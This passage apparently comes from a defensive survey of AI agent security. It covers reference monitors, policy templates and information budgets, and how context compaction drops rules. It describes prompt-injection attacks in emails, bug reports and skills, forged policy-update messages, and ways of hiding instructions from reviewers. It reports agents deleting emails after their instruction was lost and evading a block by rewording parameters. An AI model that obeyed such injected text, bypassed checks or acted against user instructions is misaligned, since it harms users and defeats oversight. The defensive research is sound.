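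On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues set it to approve every expansion. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. But AgentDojo is a weak test of mid-task changes, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a new plan or policy, according to Xiang and colleagues.

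### Approving single actions

A harness can also keep the rules fixed and ask the user to approve each action. Claude Code's *permission modes* documentation describes a Manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. This works for tasks nobody foresaw, and approving one action doesn't grant lasting permission. But it takes the user's time, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. The user also may not know whether to approve. A developer asked to approve an upload to docs.example has to find out whether the documentation has moved there.

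### Three models with separate inputs

Trident, published in November 2026, uses elements of all these methods. Its main example is a request in which part of the plan has to be filled in from an email. Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, with an invoice and some other requests. The user asks the agent to take care of what the caterer wants, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two passages to the email. One gives new bank details for the payment, and the other asks for the attendee list, including dietary and access needs, to be sent to an outside address.

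Trident divides the work among three models:

| Model | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request, tool definitions, trusted data and short answers about untrusted data | Proposes tool calls and questions |
| Data model | Untrusted text, such as the caterer's email | Answers one question at a time in a fixed format, without access to tools |
| Policy model | The request, the administrator's policy and tool definitions | Writes the policies for the task |

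A reference monitor controls what passes between the models. It sits outside them, checks every action and cannot be bypassed. The monitor stores untrusted text under a label called a handle. The planner can put the handle into a tool call, for example as the body of an email, without seeing the text.

The policy model finishes before any model reads the email. When the monitor later blocks a call, it does not report this to the policy model. The email may have influenced the planner's choice of call, so a policy written in response to the block could reflect the attacker's wishes.

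### The root policy, the ceiling and the task policy

Three layers of policy apply to the caterer task:

| Layer | Author | What it allows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Root policy | The administrator, before deployment | Mail within the company and to vendors on file; payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file |
| Task ceiling | The policy model | One payment to a vendor on file; mail to Jane and one vendor contact |
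| Task policy at the start | The policy model | Reading Jane's email and replying to her, but no payment yet |

Before the task begins, the monitor checks that each layer fits inside the one above:

*A*(task policy) ⊆ *A*(ceiling) ⊆ *A*(root)

It makes the same check for sequences of calls, because a policy can limit their order and number. A rule that applied to each call separately would allow any number of $5,000 payments.

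The task policy can grow during the task through policy templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in later. The administrator writes the templates. The policy model chooses the ones a task needs and can make them stricter, but cannot write new ones. The payment template permits one payment of up to $5,000 to account *θ* if *θ* comes from the record of a vendor on file. The monitor checks in advance that the template stays within the ceiling for every value *θ* could take.

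The planner queries the data model for the vendor that sent the invoice, and the data model returns Panera. The planner looks up Panera in the company's vendor records, and the monitor copies the account number from there into the template without using a model. The task policy now allows one payment to that account. A second template allows one email to Panera's contact on file. The attacker's account number came from the email, not a vendor record, so it cannot fill the blank, and the outside address is excluded for the same reason.

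No trusted record contains the amount, so Trident takes it from the email, up to the $5,000 cap. An attacker could therefore raise the bill to that amount, but the money would still go to a vendor on file. If the user mentions a lower limit in the request, the policy model can lower the cap.

The security team in the company example could write a template that permits one documentation upload to host *θ* if *θ* is on the approved list. The ticket's author could then have the agent upload to docs.example but not to drop.example. The administrative policy W also limits permissions to approved hosts, but it lets maintainers write those permissions, whereas here the ticket's author only chooses a host.

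### Approvals and amendments

Suppose the caterer also asks for a small damage fee. A second payment to Panera would satisfy the root policy but exceed the ceiling, so the monitor shows the user the exact call, with untrusted values marked. If the user approves, the call runs once and the rules stay the same. The monitor rejects a payment to the attacker's account without asking the user, because the root policy forbids it and the user cannot override that policy.

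If all of a call's inputs are trusted, the monitor approves the call on the user's behalf. Untrusted text may still have influenced the planner's decision to make such a call, for example to delete one of the user's files. Sixteen of the 90 attacks in Trident's tests had goals like this, which didn't require a value from the attacker. Fewer than 1% of attempts at these attacks succeeded, and each success came after a request that the user would have seen.

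A user who expects several more payments can ask for an amendment, a new rule that lasts until the task ends and may go beyond the ceiling. The policy model drafts it from the user's words, the trusted inputs and the earlier policies. The monitor checks the draft against the root policy, then installs it only if the user confirms that exact version.

### How far untrusted text can steer the plan

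The planner needs some information from the email, and an attacker can influence every answer it receives. Trident therefore limits the amount of information. Each answer with *r* possible values costs log<sub>2</sub> *r* bits from an influence budget, *β*. A report that a query or call succeeded or failed costs one bit from a feedback budget, *σ*, if the result might depend on something hidden from the planner. (This *σ* is unrelated to the one used earlier for signatures.)

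For the caterer's email, the planner checks whether there is an invoice, which takes 1 bit, and which of the three vendors sent it, which takes log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. The amount and a draft reply use no bits because the planner receives only handles to them.

An observable trace is the sequence of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that run, leaving out the text behind handles. If the user's input, the trusted data and the models' random choices stay the same, only the charged answers can change the trace. Answers with *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>*n*</sub> possible values can be combined in

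*r*<sub>1</sub> × … × *r*<sub>*n*</sub> = 2<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *r*<sub>1</sub> + … + log<sub>2</sub> *r*<sub>*n*</sub></sup> ≤ 2<sup>*β*+*σ*</sup>

ways. With *β* = 3 and *σ* = 1, for instance, the planner could receive three yes-or-no answers and one report of success or failure. These have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, so whatever the attacker writes, the agent can follow at most 16 different traces. With both budgets at zero, it can follow only one. The proof also covers questions that depend on earlier answers, and the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

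The limit restricts the number of possible traces, but a single bit can be enough to choose a harmful action if the policy permits it. Real tasks also need far more than 4 bits. The median run in Trident's main test used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total allow nearly 17 million traces, so a company would have to rely mainly on its policies to prevent harm.

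### Results on tasks that depend on data

The researchers built a benchmark, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 43 of them, the request leaves at least part of the plan to the content that contains the injection. Each task has two attacks, written in four styles.

Trident completed 54% to 74% of attacked runs, depending on which of four models it used. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1. FIDES labels data by how far it can be trusted and hides untrusted values from the planner. An "attentive user" rejects every request that shows the attacker's target. The researchers simulated these decisions rather than testing real people.

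| System | Attacked runs completed | Attacks that succeed if every request is approved | Attacks that succeed with an attentive user | Requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | – | – |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% | 2.09 |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | – | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 1.19 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.91 |

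Some attacks on Progent succeeded without the attentive user seeing the attacker's target, because Progent had already widened its policy after reading the injected text.

Trident did not have the highest completion rate with every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked runs, compared with 64.4% for Trident, but FIDES made more requests. The FIDES planner also read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those runs, after which only the user's review could stop the attack.

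On AgentDojo, Trident completed 64% to 84% of attacked runs and made about one request every two runs. At most 0.1% of attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted every AgentDojo attack without a defence, and Trident lowered its completion rate from 86.8% to 82.4%. The researchers avoided the newest models, which are trained to resist such attacks, so a company that uses one may benefit less.

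Only 6% to 9% of Trident's approval requests on ReplanInject showed the attacker's call. Most were for legitimate actions, so a user could get used to approving them. Tasks such as "do what this email says" remained the hardest. If the user approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks on those tasks succeeded, because the attacker's instruction looks like the instructions the user asked the agent to follow.

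The researchers set the budgets too high to affect these results. When they recalculated the GPT-4.1 results with a cap of 32 bits on each budget, completed runs fell from 54.2% to 49.0% and successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%. With that model, Trident also cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent.

### What Trident takes on trust

Trident's guarantees depend on the administrator correctly identifying which sources an attacker cannot write to. If an outsider can register as a vendor, the vendor record will contain the outsider's account, and the monitor will copy it into the payment template. The design also assumes that tools correctly report facts such as an email's sender, and that the user is honest. If an attacker persuades the user to approve a harmful call or ask for a harmful amendment, only the root policy limits the damage.

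An administrator must write the root policy by hand and may leave gaps. One AgentDojo attack succeeded because the root policy let any Slack task visit any web page. But in these tests, a detailed root policy mattered less than one might expect. With a generic policy that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change, Trident completed the user's task in 52.5% of attacked runs, and no attack succeeded when the user was attentive.

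ReplanInject does not cover how the administrator of a coding agent should class AGENTS.md. If the file is classed as untrusted, the planner cannot read the maintainer's coding conventions, but if it is classed as trusted, all its text reaches the planner directly, including anything a contributor or a build script has added. Before trusting such a file, the company would have to verify its author, for example with the signature check described earlier.

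### Rules a model proposes and an administrator confirms

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also has a model write rules, but completes most of the work before deployment. The model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks. An SMT solver then checks the drafts against human-written security requirements.

For rule O, the requirement would be that the agent never uploads to a host outside the approved list. The solver looks for a combination of circumstances *r* and a verdict *v* that the policy produces but the requirement forbids:

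∃ *r*, *v*: Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Requirement(*r*, *v*)

If it finds one, such as an unlisted host with the verdict "allow", the model revises the rules. If none exists, an administrator reviews the set, and ActGov freezes it. While the agent works, ActGov still determines which tools each request needs, but no tool result can add a rule.

The solver can search every case because ActGov describes each action with a fixed set of properties, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A model determines some of these properties at runtime. If the model mislabels the outsider's host as supplied by the user, the frozen rules may give the wrong verdict even though the solver's proof is correct.

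Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on third-party instructions. They used half of the attack cases to develop the rules and the other half for testing. When there was no attack, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of tasks with ActGov, 77% without a defence, 22% with Progent and none with CaMeL. ActGov reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.6% to 0.7%.

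Those rules suited the tasks they came from. When the researchers used rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A company that adds new tools would probably have to repeat the drafting and review before its agents could use them effectively. Nobody has compared ActGov and Trident on the same tasks.

### When agents edit their own rules

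Many agents edit their own instruction and memory files by design, so that users don't have to repeat corrections. Attackers can exploit this, as the planted memories showed, but ordinary edits also raise the question of how much an agent may change without asking.

Anthropic notes that text in CLAUDE.md does not change what Claude Code allows, so an agent that adds a coding convention there gains no permissions. The agent does gain permissions if it adds an "allow" rule to a settings file or a hook that approves calls.

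Some text edits still widen what an agent does in practice. If a sentence in AGENTS.md is the only thing preventing uploads of customer data, deleting it removes the restriction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the opposite change. An agent has saved a note to retry failed tasks with a shorter plan. After it discovers that some tasks failed because it lacked the user's consent, it rewrites the note to require confirmation before acting on external accounts. This turns a performance tip into a safety rule, which the survey ranks above the agent's own planning but below the user's instructions and system policy. Progent's solver can detect whether an edit narrows or expands a policy, but only if the policy is structured, so a harness would need a person or a model to judge edits to a note like this one.

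A coding agent that installs a package can then do whatever the package can do, even though the agent's written rules haven't changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a hash of its system prompt, model, tools and memory. A change to any of these would invalidate the credentials until somebody authorised the agent again. An agent that saves notes to memory every few minutes would lose its credentials each time, so a company might limit the hash to tools and permission settings. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's goals as another thing to control, because changing the goal can change which later actions count as authorised.

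Another approach is to test a change before keeping it. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes the change, but outside software keeps it only if the agent then does better on the problem the change was meant to fix and no worse on a set of protected cases. This can catch a harmful edit only if one of the protected cases covers the harm. For example, a note permitting uploads to any host might well make releases faster and pass if no protected case checks where uploads go.

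Reversing an edit may not undo its effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that an agent may have saved other memories while following an edited file that it loads in every session. Those memories remain after someone restores the file. A user who deletes a bad rule should therefore also check what the agent has saved since the rule was added.

### What confirmation products require

Some folders, including `.git`, `.claude` and `.vscode`, contain settings or code that can run automatically. Claude Code does not automatically approve writes to these folders unless the user has turned on, or made available, a mode that bypasses permission checks. Administrators can disable that mode.

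These folders don't include the top level of a repository, where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md usually are. In the mode that accepts file edits automatically, the agent can change ordinary files in the working directory without asking. Unless Anthropic protects the instruction files separately, the agent can also change the rules it will load in its next session. The company could add its own "ask" rule for edits to the instruction files.

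A person doesn't always decide whether an action may proceed, even when Claude Code checks it. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code normally starts interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a classifier decides. Two restrictions make it harder for an agent to loosen this review. A repository's settings file cannot turn on auto mode or the bypass mode. The classifier also trusts only the remote repositories configured when the session began, so an agent cannot make a new one trusted by adding it during a task.

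Gemini CLI has an experimental feature called Auto Memory that drafts new memories and skills from past sessions. It saves each one as a proposed edit and applies nothing until the user approves it. The research system in *EvoAgent* (2026) updates a user's profile directly with what the user has explicitly said, but asks for confirmation if it has inferred a preference from repeated behaviour. Its agents cannot write skills directly, because a skill can determine which tools an agent has.

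When an agent proposes an edit, the user sees the new wording but may not see where it came from. If the agent proposes to remember that the security team has approved uploads to drop.example, and that claim came from a stranger's bug report, the developer needs to know. The harness could record which files and messages the agent read before drafting the note, and show that list beside it. Without this record, the developer and the agent may later be unable to tell a user's own entry from one that a skill inserted. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) identifies this problem in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

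## Does an authentic rule still govern when the agent acts?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until told to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's report that the agent tried to delete emails anyway and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Nobody had forged or altered the rule. Yue explained, in a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction".

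Compaction replaces an overlong history with a shorter version. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the harness usually waits until the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window. It then asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary.

### Three ways to lose a rule

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, names the property at stake policy-carriage integrity. The text that the model receives just before it acts must contain every trusted rule that could apply, with its meaning and references intact. The harness doesn't yet know which action the model will choose, so it has to include the rules for all of them:

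*A*<sup>+</sup> = ⋃<sub>*α* ∈ *C*</sub> Applicable(*α*)

*C* is the set of actions that the available tools allow, and Applicable(*α*) is the set of rules that govern action *α*.

Suppose a developer has told the agent not to delete release files unless a verification succeeds. The rule can fail in three ways:

- Eviction: the rule is missing, because the harness cut the oldest messages to make room.
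- Semantic weakening: a summary has turned the rule into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade.
- Misbinding: the words survive but now refer to something else. If the rule mentions "the previous result" and the agent has since run a different check, that check's success seems to permit the deletion.

A summary can also make a rule stricter than the original. Santos-Grueiro counts this as a loss of usefulness, not of security.

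### Where the harness keeps the rule

Santos-Grueiro tested how much a rule's survival depends on where the harness stores it. The test used recorded runs of agents built with AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, and with OpenHands. From these came 1,996 moments at which an agent was about to act. The replay placed a rule either in a protected system message or early in the ordinary history, then varied the pressure on the available space:

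*ρ* = (length of the history and other data) / (space left for them)

The space left excludes the system text, tool definitions, final request, rules and room for the model's reply. Above *ρ* = 1, some content has to be removed. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived.

| How the harness shortens the history | Where the rule is | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 | *ρ* = 2 | *ρ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
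| AutoGen, fixed length limit | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, fixed length limit | History | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | History | 43% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenHands, drops old events | System message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops old events | History | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarises old events | History | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

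These figures come from a stress test. In the original recordings, *ρ* never exceeded 0.12, so none of those agents came close to losing a rule this way. The replay also does not show how often real applications keep important rules in ordinary history.

A second test used artificial histories modelled on five kinds of agent. When the history fit within the context limit, every method kept the rules. Simple truncation and rolling summaries failed in 7 of 10 cases of moderate overflow and in all 10 severe cases. The agents' own configured methods failed in 3 of the moderate cases and 4 of the severe ones. Copying the exact rules into every context never failed.

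Copying can fail because the rules may not all fit. In 25 of 48 tests of this problem, a harness that copied whatever fitted called the model with some rules missing. When Santos-Grueiro added a check that the complete set fitted, the harness stopped in all 25 cases instead of calling the model.

### Whether a missing rule leads to a harmful action

Losing a rule matters only if the agent then does something the rule forbade. Santos-Grueiro gave five models neutral requests, such as finishing a cleanup, with an unsafe tool available. In 90 runs, no model proposed an unsafe action, so a missing rule did not by itself produce unsafe behaviour.

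The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs, so that result is narrower than it appears. With no failures in those 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the rule in every run. In a separate, less controlled comparison, models disclosed a secret field in 4 of 24 document tasks when the rule was absent and in none when it was present.

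*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much larger effect across seven models. No agent broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

In Chen's experiment, the final request was for something the rule prohibited, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer, whereas the requests in Santos-Grueiro's could be completed safely. Chen also separated company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, from prohibitions that models respect anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company-specific rules and by 6 for the other prohibitions. Rule O belongs with the company-specific rules, since nothing else would lead a model that has lost O to refuse an upload to an ordinary-looking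 host.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

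Summaries often omit rules. The summarisers that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, mostly open-weight models, kept 17% of users' constraints on average. Salle and colleagues tested stronger commercial models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. About one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. In recordings of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its goal and progress by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may have been written only in the conversation that was summarised.

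An outsider can also make the loss more likely. Chen placed an instruction in a tool result for the summariser to leave out the rules. One fixed wording never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but another, a request to drop policy notes to save space, led to violations in 65% of runs. A bug report could carry such a line, and a filter looking for harmful commands might miss it because the line would contain no instruction to upload anything.

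### Keeping the rule in front of the model

The simplest repair is to keep rules out of the text that the harness summarises. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, because the harness preserved that message. For rules stored elsewhere, Chen proposes constraint pinning, in which the harness saves each rule separately and reinserts its exact wording after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Claude Code already does something similar when it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction, but it has no such copy of an instruction that the developer only typed.

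Wang, Zhang and colleagues automated the saving step with a separate program that extracts users' constraints from the conversation and appends them to the summary. The program kept more than 90% of the constraints.

Pinning guarantees that the model sees the rule, but not that it obeys it. When Chen added a forged message announcing that an "operator policy update" had replaced the pinned rules, agents broke those rules in 17% of runs. Adding a note that conversation text could not override the rules lowered this to 10%. The model had no reliable way to tell a real update from a forged one. Edelman and colleagues found the same weakness with forged user messages.

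### Checking the action instead of reminding the model

A reference monitor, such as Trident's, avoids this problem because it checks each action against rules stored outside the model's context. If compaction has removed O from the context and the agent requests an upload to drop.example, the monitor still has the approved list and blocks the upload.

However, a list of approved hosts cannot stop every harmful upload. Suppose the outsider files a bug report asking for the contents of a settings file that holds passwords. The agent reads the report, opens the file and tries to post the contents in a reply on the company's public bug tracker. If the tracker is on the approved list, O permits the reply. To block it, the monitor needs information about what led to the action.

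Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE that records this history. Each message, tool call and tool result becomes an event in a graph, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Administrators write policies in Datalog, a logic language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. In the bug tracker case, the graph would contain these facts:

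| Event | What happens | Recorded facts |
|---|---|---|
| *v*1 | The developer asks the agent to answer the bug report | – |
| *v*2 | The bug report reaches the agent | UntrustedInput(v2) |
| *v*3 | The settings file reaches the agent | SensitiveInput(v3) |
| *v*4 | The agent tries to post a reply | ExternalSend(v4), DependsOn(v4, v2), DependsOn(v4, v3) |

The policy has five rules. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

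```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks the bug report, *v*2, as tainted. The reply depends on *v*2, so the second rule marks *v*4 as tainted too. The third and fourth rules pass the secret label from *v*3 to *v*4 in the same way. All three conditions of the last rule hold for *v*4, so the monitor blocks the reply. If the agent had never opened the settings file, HasSecret(v4) would not follow and the reply would go out.

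The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so the labels pass through any number of steps. If the agent first writes a summary and bases its reply on that, the summary inherits both labels, so compaction doesn't erase them as long as FORGE also records the summarising step. Rephrasing the passwords or the request doesn't help the outsider, because the policy depends on links between events, not on wording.

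Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied action never runs if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate. FORGE covers tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common libraries. It would not intercept a network connection that a program opened in some other way.

### What FORGE blocked, and what it cost

The researchers compared agents with and without FORGE on several kinds of task. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o with a prompt that repeats the user's request after each set of tool results.

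| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Successful thefts of a secret file | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unapproved database queries in 15 drug-safety analyses | 40 | 0 |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

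The customer-service agents did better under enforcement because FORGE explains each refusal, so the agents can correct themselves. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose from 39% to 70%. The policies it enforced closely followed the benchmark's own rules, so a company with less precise rules would probably see a smaller gain.

FORGE treats everything in a model's input as a possible influence on its output, so one untrusted document can taint everything that follows. On AgentDojo, the agent completed only 33% of the tasks under a policy that blocked every consequential action after untrusted input. The policy in the table also checks where each argument came from. For example, it allows an email to an address the user supplied, even if the agent has since read a stranger's message. This check nearly doubled the completion rate, but the rate was still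 well below that without FORGE.

The checks are fast, with a median time under one millisecond in the customer-service tests. Retrying after a refusal takes longer, and the average drug-safety analysis went from 59 seconds to 67.

### Permissions that expire

FORGE checks whether an action's history is acceptable. A monitor may also have to check whether an earlier approval still covers the current action. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores each approval as a grant. A grant from a user's approval applies to one session and one exact combination of tool and parameters, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

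If a developer approves an upload of one build to ci.example, AGATE's grant does not cover a different file or host. AGATE also records recent requests that crossed a protected boundary and asks for approval again if the agent repeats one, even if the grant has uses left. A grant can come only from the harness's own record of the approval or from an operator's setting, not from a sentence claiming that someone has approved the action.

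One test used a memory file that falsely claimed the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator had not declared any tools as allowed, AGATE denied the agent's refund request because the claim had no matching grant. If the operator has allowed the refund tool in general, the protection is weaker because the request needs no grant, but AGATE can still check where the data in the request came from.

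The data check compares the request with text the agent has read. It produced eight denials across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents and two from mistaken matches on file names. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

The check also missed a harmful action in a simulated mailbox cleanup. AGATE blocked a request, the agent rewrote the parameters, and a later call to the permanent-deletion tool went through. A system that matches text can lose track of data once the wording changes. FORGE's recorded links would remain after the rewording, but they also cover many harmless actions that only came after the untrusted text.

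These tests don't show how much AGATE reduces successful attacks. It blocked actions in one harness and only recorded them in another, so comparing the two mixes the monitor's effect with differences between the harnesses. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also did not measure how much the checks slow a task.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a rule about a specific action if a program can observe everything the rule mentions. O qualifies because every upload request names a host. Yue's instruction also qualifies, since a monitor could block the deletion tool until the user approved a particular list of emails.

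A policy that blocks actions can also enforce some rules that require an action, once somebody rewrites them as conditions. In one of FORGE's case studies, a coding agent may not send its changes to a shared repository until a security scan has passed on every edit. The policy cannot make the agent run the scan, but it blocks the next step until the agent does. It relies on the scanner's recorded result, so the agent cannot satisfy it by reporting that the scan passed.

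| Rule | What the decision depends on | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload only to approved hosts | The host in the request | Monitor |
| Spend at most $100 per purchase | The amount in the request | Monitor |
| Scan every edit before sharing it | The order of recorded events | Monitor |
| Don't reveal why a colleague is unavailable | The meaning of a reply | A model, with the monitor acting on its answer |
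| Write clear code | Taste and circumstances | The agent's model |
| Fix the most serious bug first | A judgement of importance | The agent's model |

The fourth rule comes from another FORGE case study, in which an assistant tells a manager when an employee is free. Under the policy, a second model checks whether the reply mentions why the employee is unavailable, such as a medical appointment. If it does, FORGE blocks the reply and the assistant tries again. FORGE reliably acts on the second model's answer, but that answer may be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues note that one miss would be a breach of privacy. A related rule in the same system, which withholds project data from clients until a vice president approves, doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

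Even an enforceable rule first has to be translated from prose into the policy. A model can do this, but it may omit or add a condition, so someone has to compare the result with the original. In the customer-service tests, the airline's written instructions told agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policy left this rule out. Agents broke it in 34% of the turns in which they called tools, with or without FORGE.

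Rules about style, judgement and priorities still depend on the agent's model, which handles conflicting text unreliably. The company can keep the wording of these rules where compaction won't remove it and have people review the agent's work. Sometimes it can also enforce a cruder rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For example, no program can decide what the maintainer meant by "Don't share internal code with outside services", but a monitor can require a person's approval whenever an agent that has read the repository tries to post outside the company. That person can decide whether four lines of an error message count as internal code, but must also review every harmless post.

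## How should an organisation administer its agents' rules?

A monitor enforces whatever rules it holds, so the company also needs a procedure for adding, changing and withdrawing them. The company can borrow most of that procedure from how programmers manage code. But some agent rules take effect as soon as a file appears in the right folder, with no release step where someone could check them. Agents can also edit many of the files that hold their own rules.

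### An inventory with an owner for each source

An organisation first needs a list of every place where its agents look for rules. For each place, the list should give the role and scope of the text, who can write there, and one person who is responsible for the contents. Vendors leave many of these places undocumented, so the security team will have to test its agent harnesses as well as read the manuals.

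At the example company, the security team would own O, the administrative policy W and the managed CLAUDE.md. The maintainer would own M and the top-level AGENTS.md, and each developer would own their instruction file and saved memory. An outside publisher writes the release skill, but only the company can decide whether to keep using it, so whoever approved it should own it. Nobody at the company owns the AGENTS.md in the outside package, so the team should configure the harness to skip that file.

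Installing one skill can change several sources of an agent's rules at once. *Skill Development Best Practices*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises that a skill's installer print a plan before writing anything. The sample plan lists the hooks, MCP servers, instruction files (including AGENTS.md) and settings files that the installer will change. After installation, a receipt matches each change to the plan, and the company keeps it with the skill's approval record. A malicious installer could leave a file out of its plan, so the company should also compare the hashes of its rule files before and after installation.

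Current products help with parts of this work:

| Task | Control in current products | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Set the organisation's rules | Managed settings in Claude Code, requirements in Codex | Rules in prose, which the model may not follow |
| Decide whether a repository's permissions apply | Claude Code waits until the developer trusts the folder | Harmful changes that arrive after the developer has trusted it |
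| Limit plugins | Claude Code administrators can restrict which marketplaces users add; catalogues can pin a commit | Web pages and servers that supply further instructions |
| Approve changes to instruction files | GitHub can require approval from named owners | Files that nobody has committed, and agents working on an unmerged change |
| Expire old rules | Codex's stored copy of online requirements has an expiry date | AGENTS.md files |
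| Withdraw a rule | Claude Code picks up most settings changes while running | Text already in an agent's context |
| Record which rules were in force | Git keeps every committed version | Which version a particular session had loaded |

### Separating proposal from approval

On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS lists who owns which paths, and a repository setting can block a change to those paths until an owner approves it. People cannot approve their own proposals. The company could list its instruction files, its skills folders and CODEOWNERS itself, since anyone who could edit CODEOWNERS without review could remove the other requirements.

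Agents can defeat this separation. If the maintainer's agent drafts a rule under its own identity and the maintainer approves it, the record shows two parties, but only one person has considered the change. The company should count an agent's proposal as coming from the person who started the agent, and should never accept an agent's approval in place of a person's.

Each approval should also apply to one exact version. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports August 2026 research by the security company Zenity Labs, which found that attackers had cloned AI skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills reached 1.7 million downloads. A company that had approved such a skill by name would have accepted the later version too. Pinning the approved version would have prevented that, but it would not have helped with the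 web-design skill that Hoppe traced, because its publisher changed only a linked page.

### What a human reviewer can see

Reading a skill before installing it is common advice, and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives some evidence of what this can catch. VirusTotal, which scans files for malicious content, analysed 35,878 skills submitted to it and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of these, 62% contained no malicious code. Their harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language, which a reviewer who checked only the scripts would have missed.

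In 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, the author had also hidden the instruction from reviewers:

| Method | Skills | Why a reviewer may miss the text |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs of blank lines | 56 | It sits far below the apparent end of the file |
| HTML comments | 28 | Web pages and previews do not display it |
| Invisible Unicode characters | 6 | Most editors show nothing, or the characters break up words that a scanner looks for |

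VirusTotal describes these counts as lower bounds. The submitted skills are also not a random sample, so the malicious share, about 18%, is not a reliable estimate for skills in general.

A reader of the raw file could therefore see the harmful text in nearly all the malicious skills, but would still have to recognise it as harmful, and authors often make it look routine. Some of it also does no obvious damage. One skill for looking up health statistics told the agent to report zero malaria incidence in Nigeria whatever the data showed. A reviewer looking for password theft or suspicious commands might miss that instruction.

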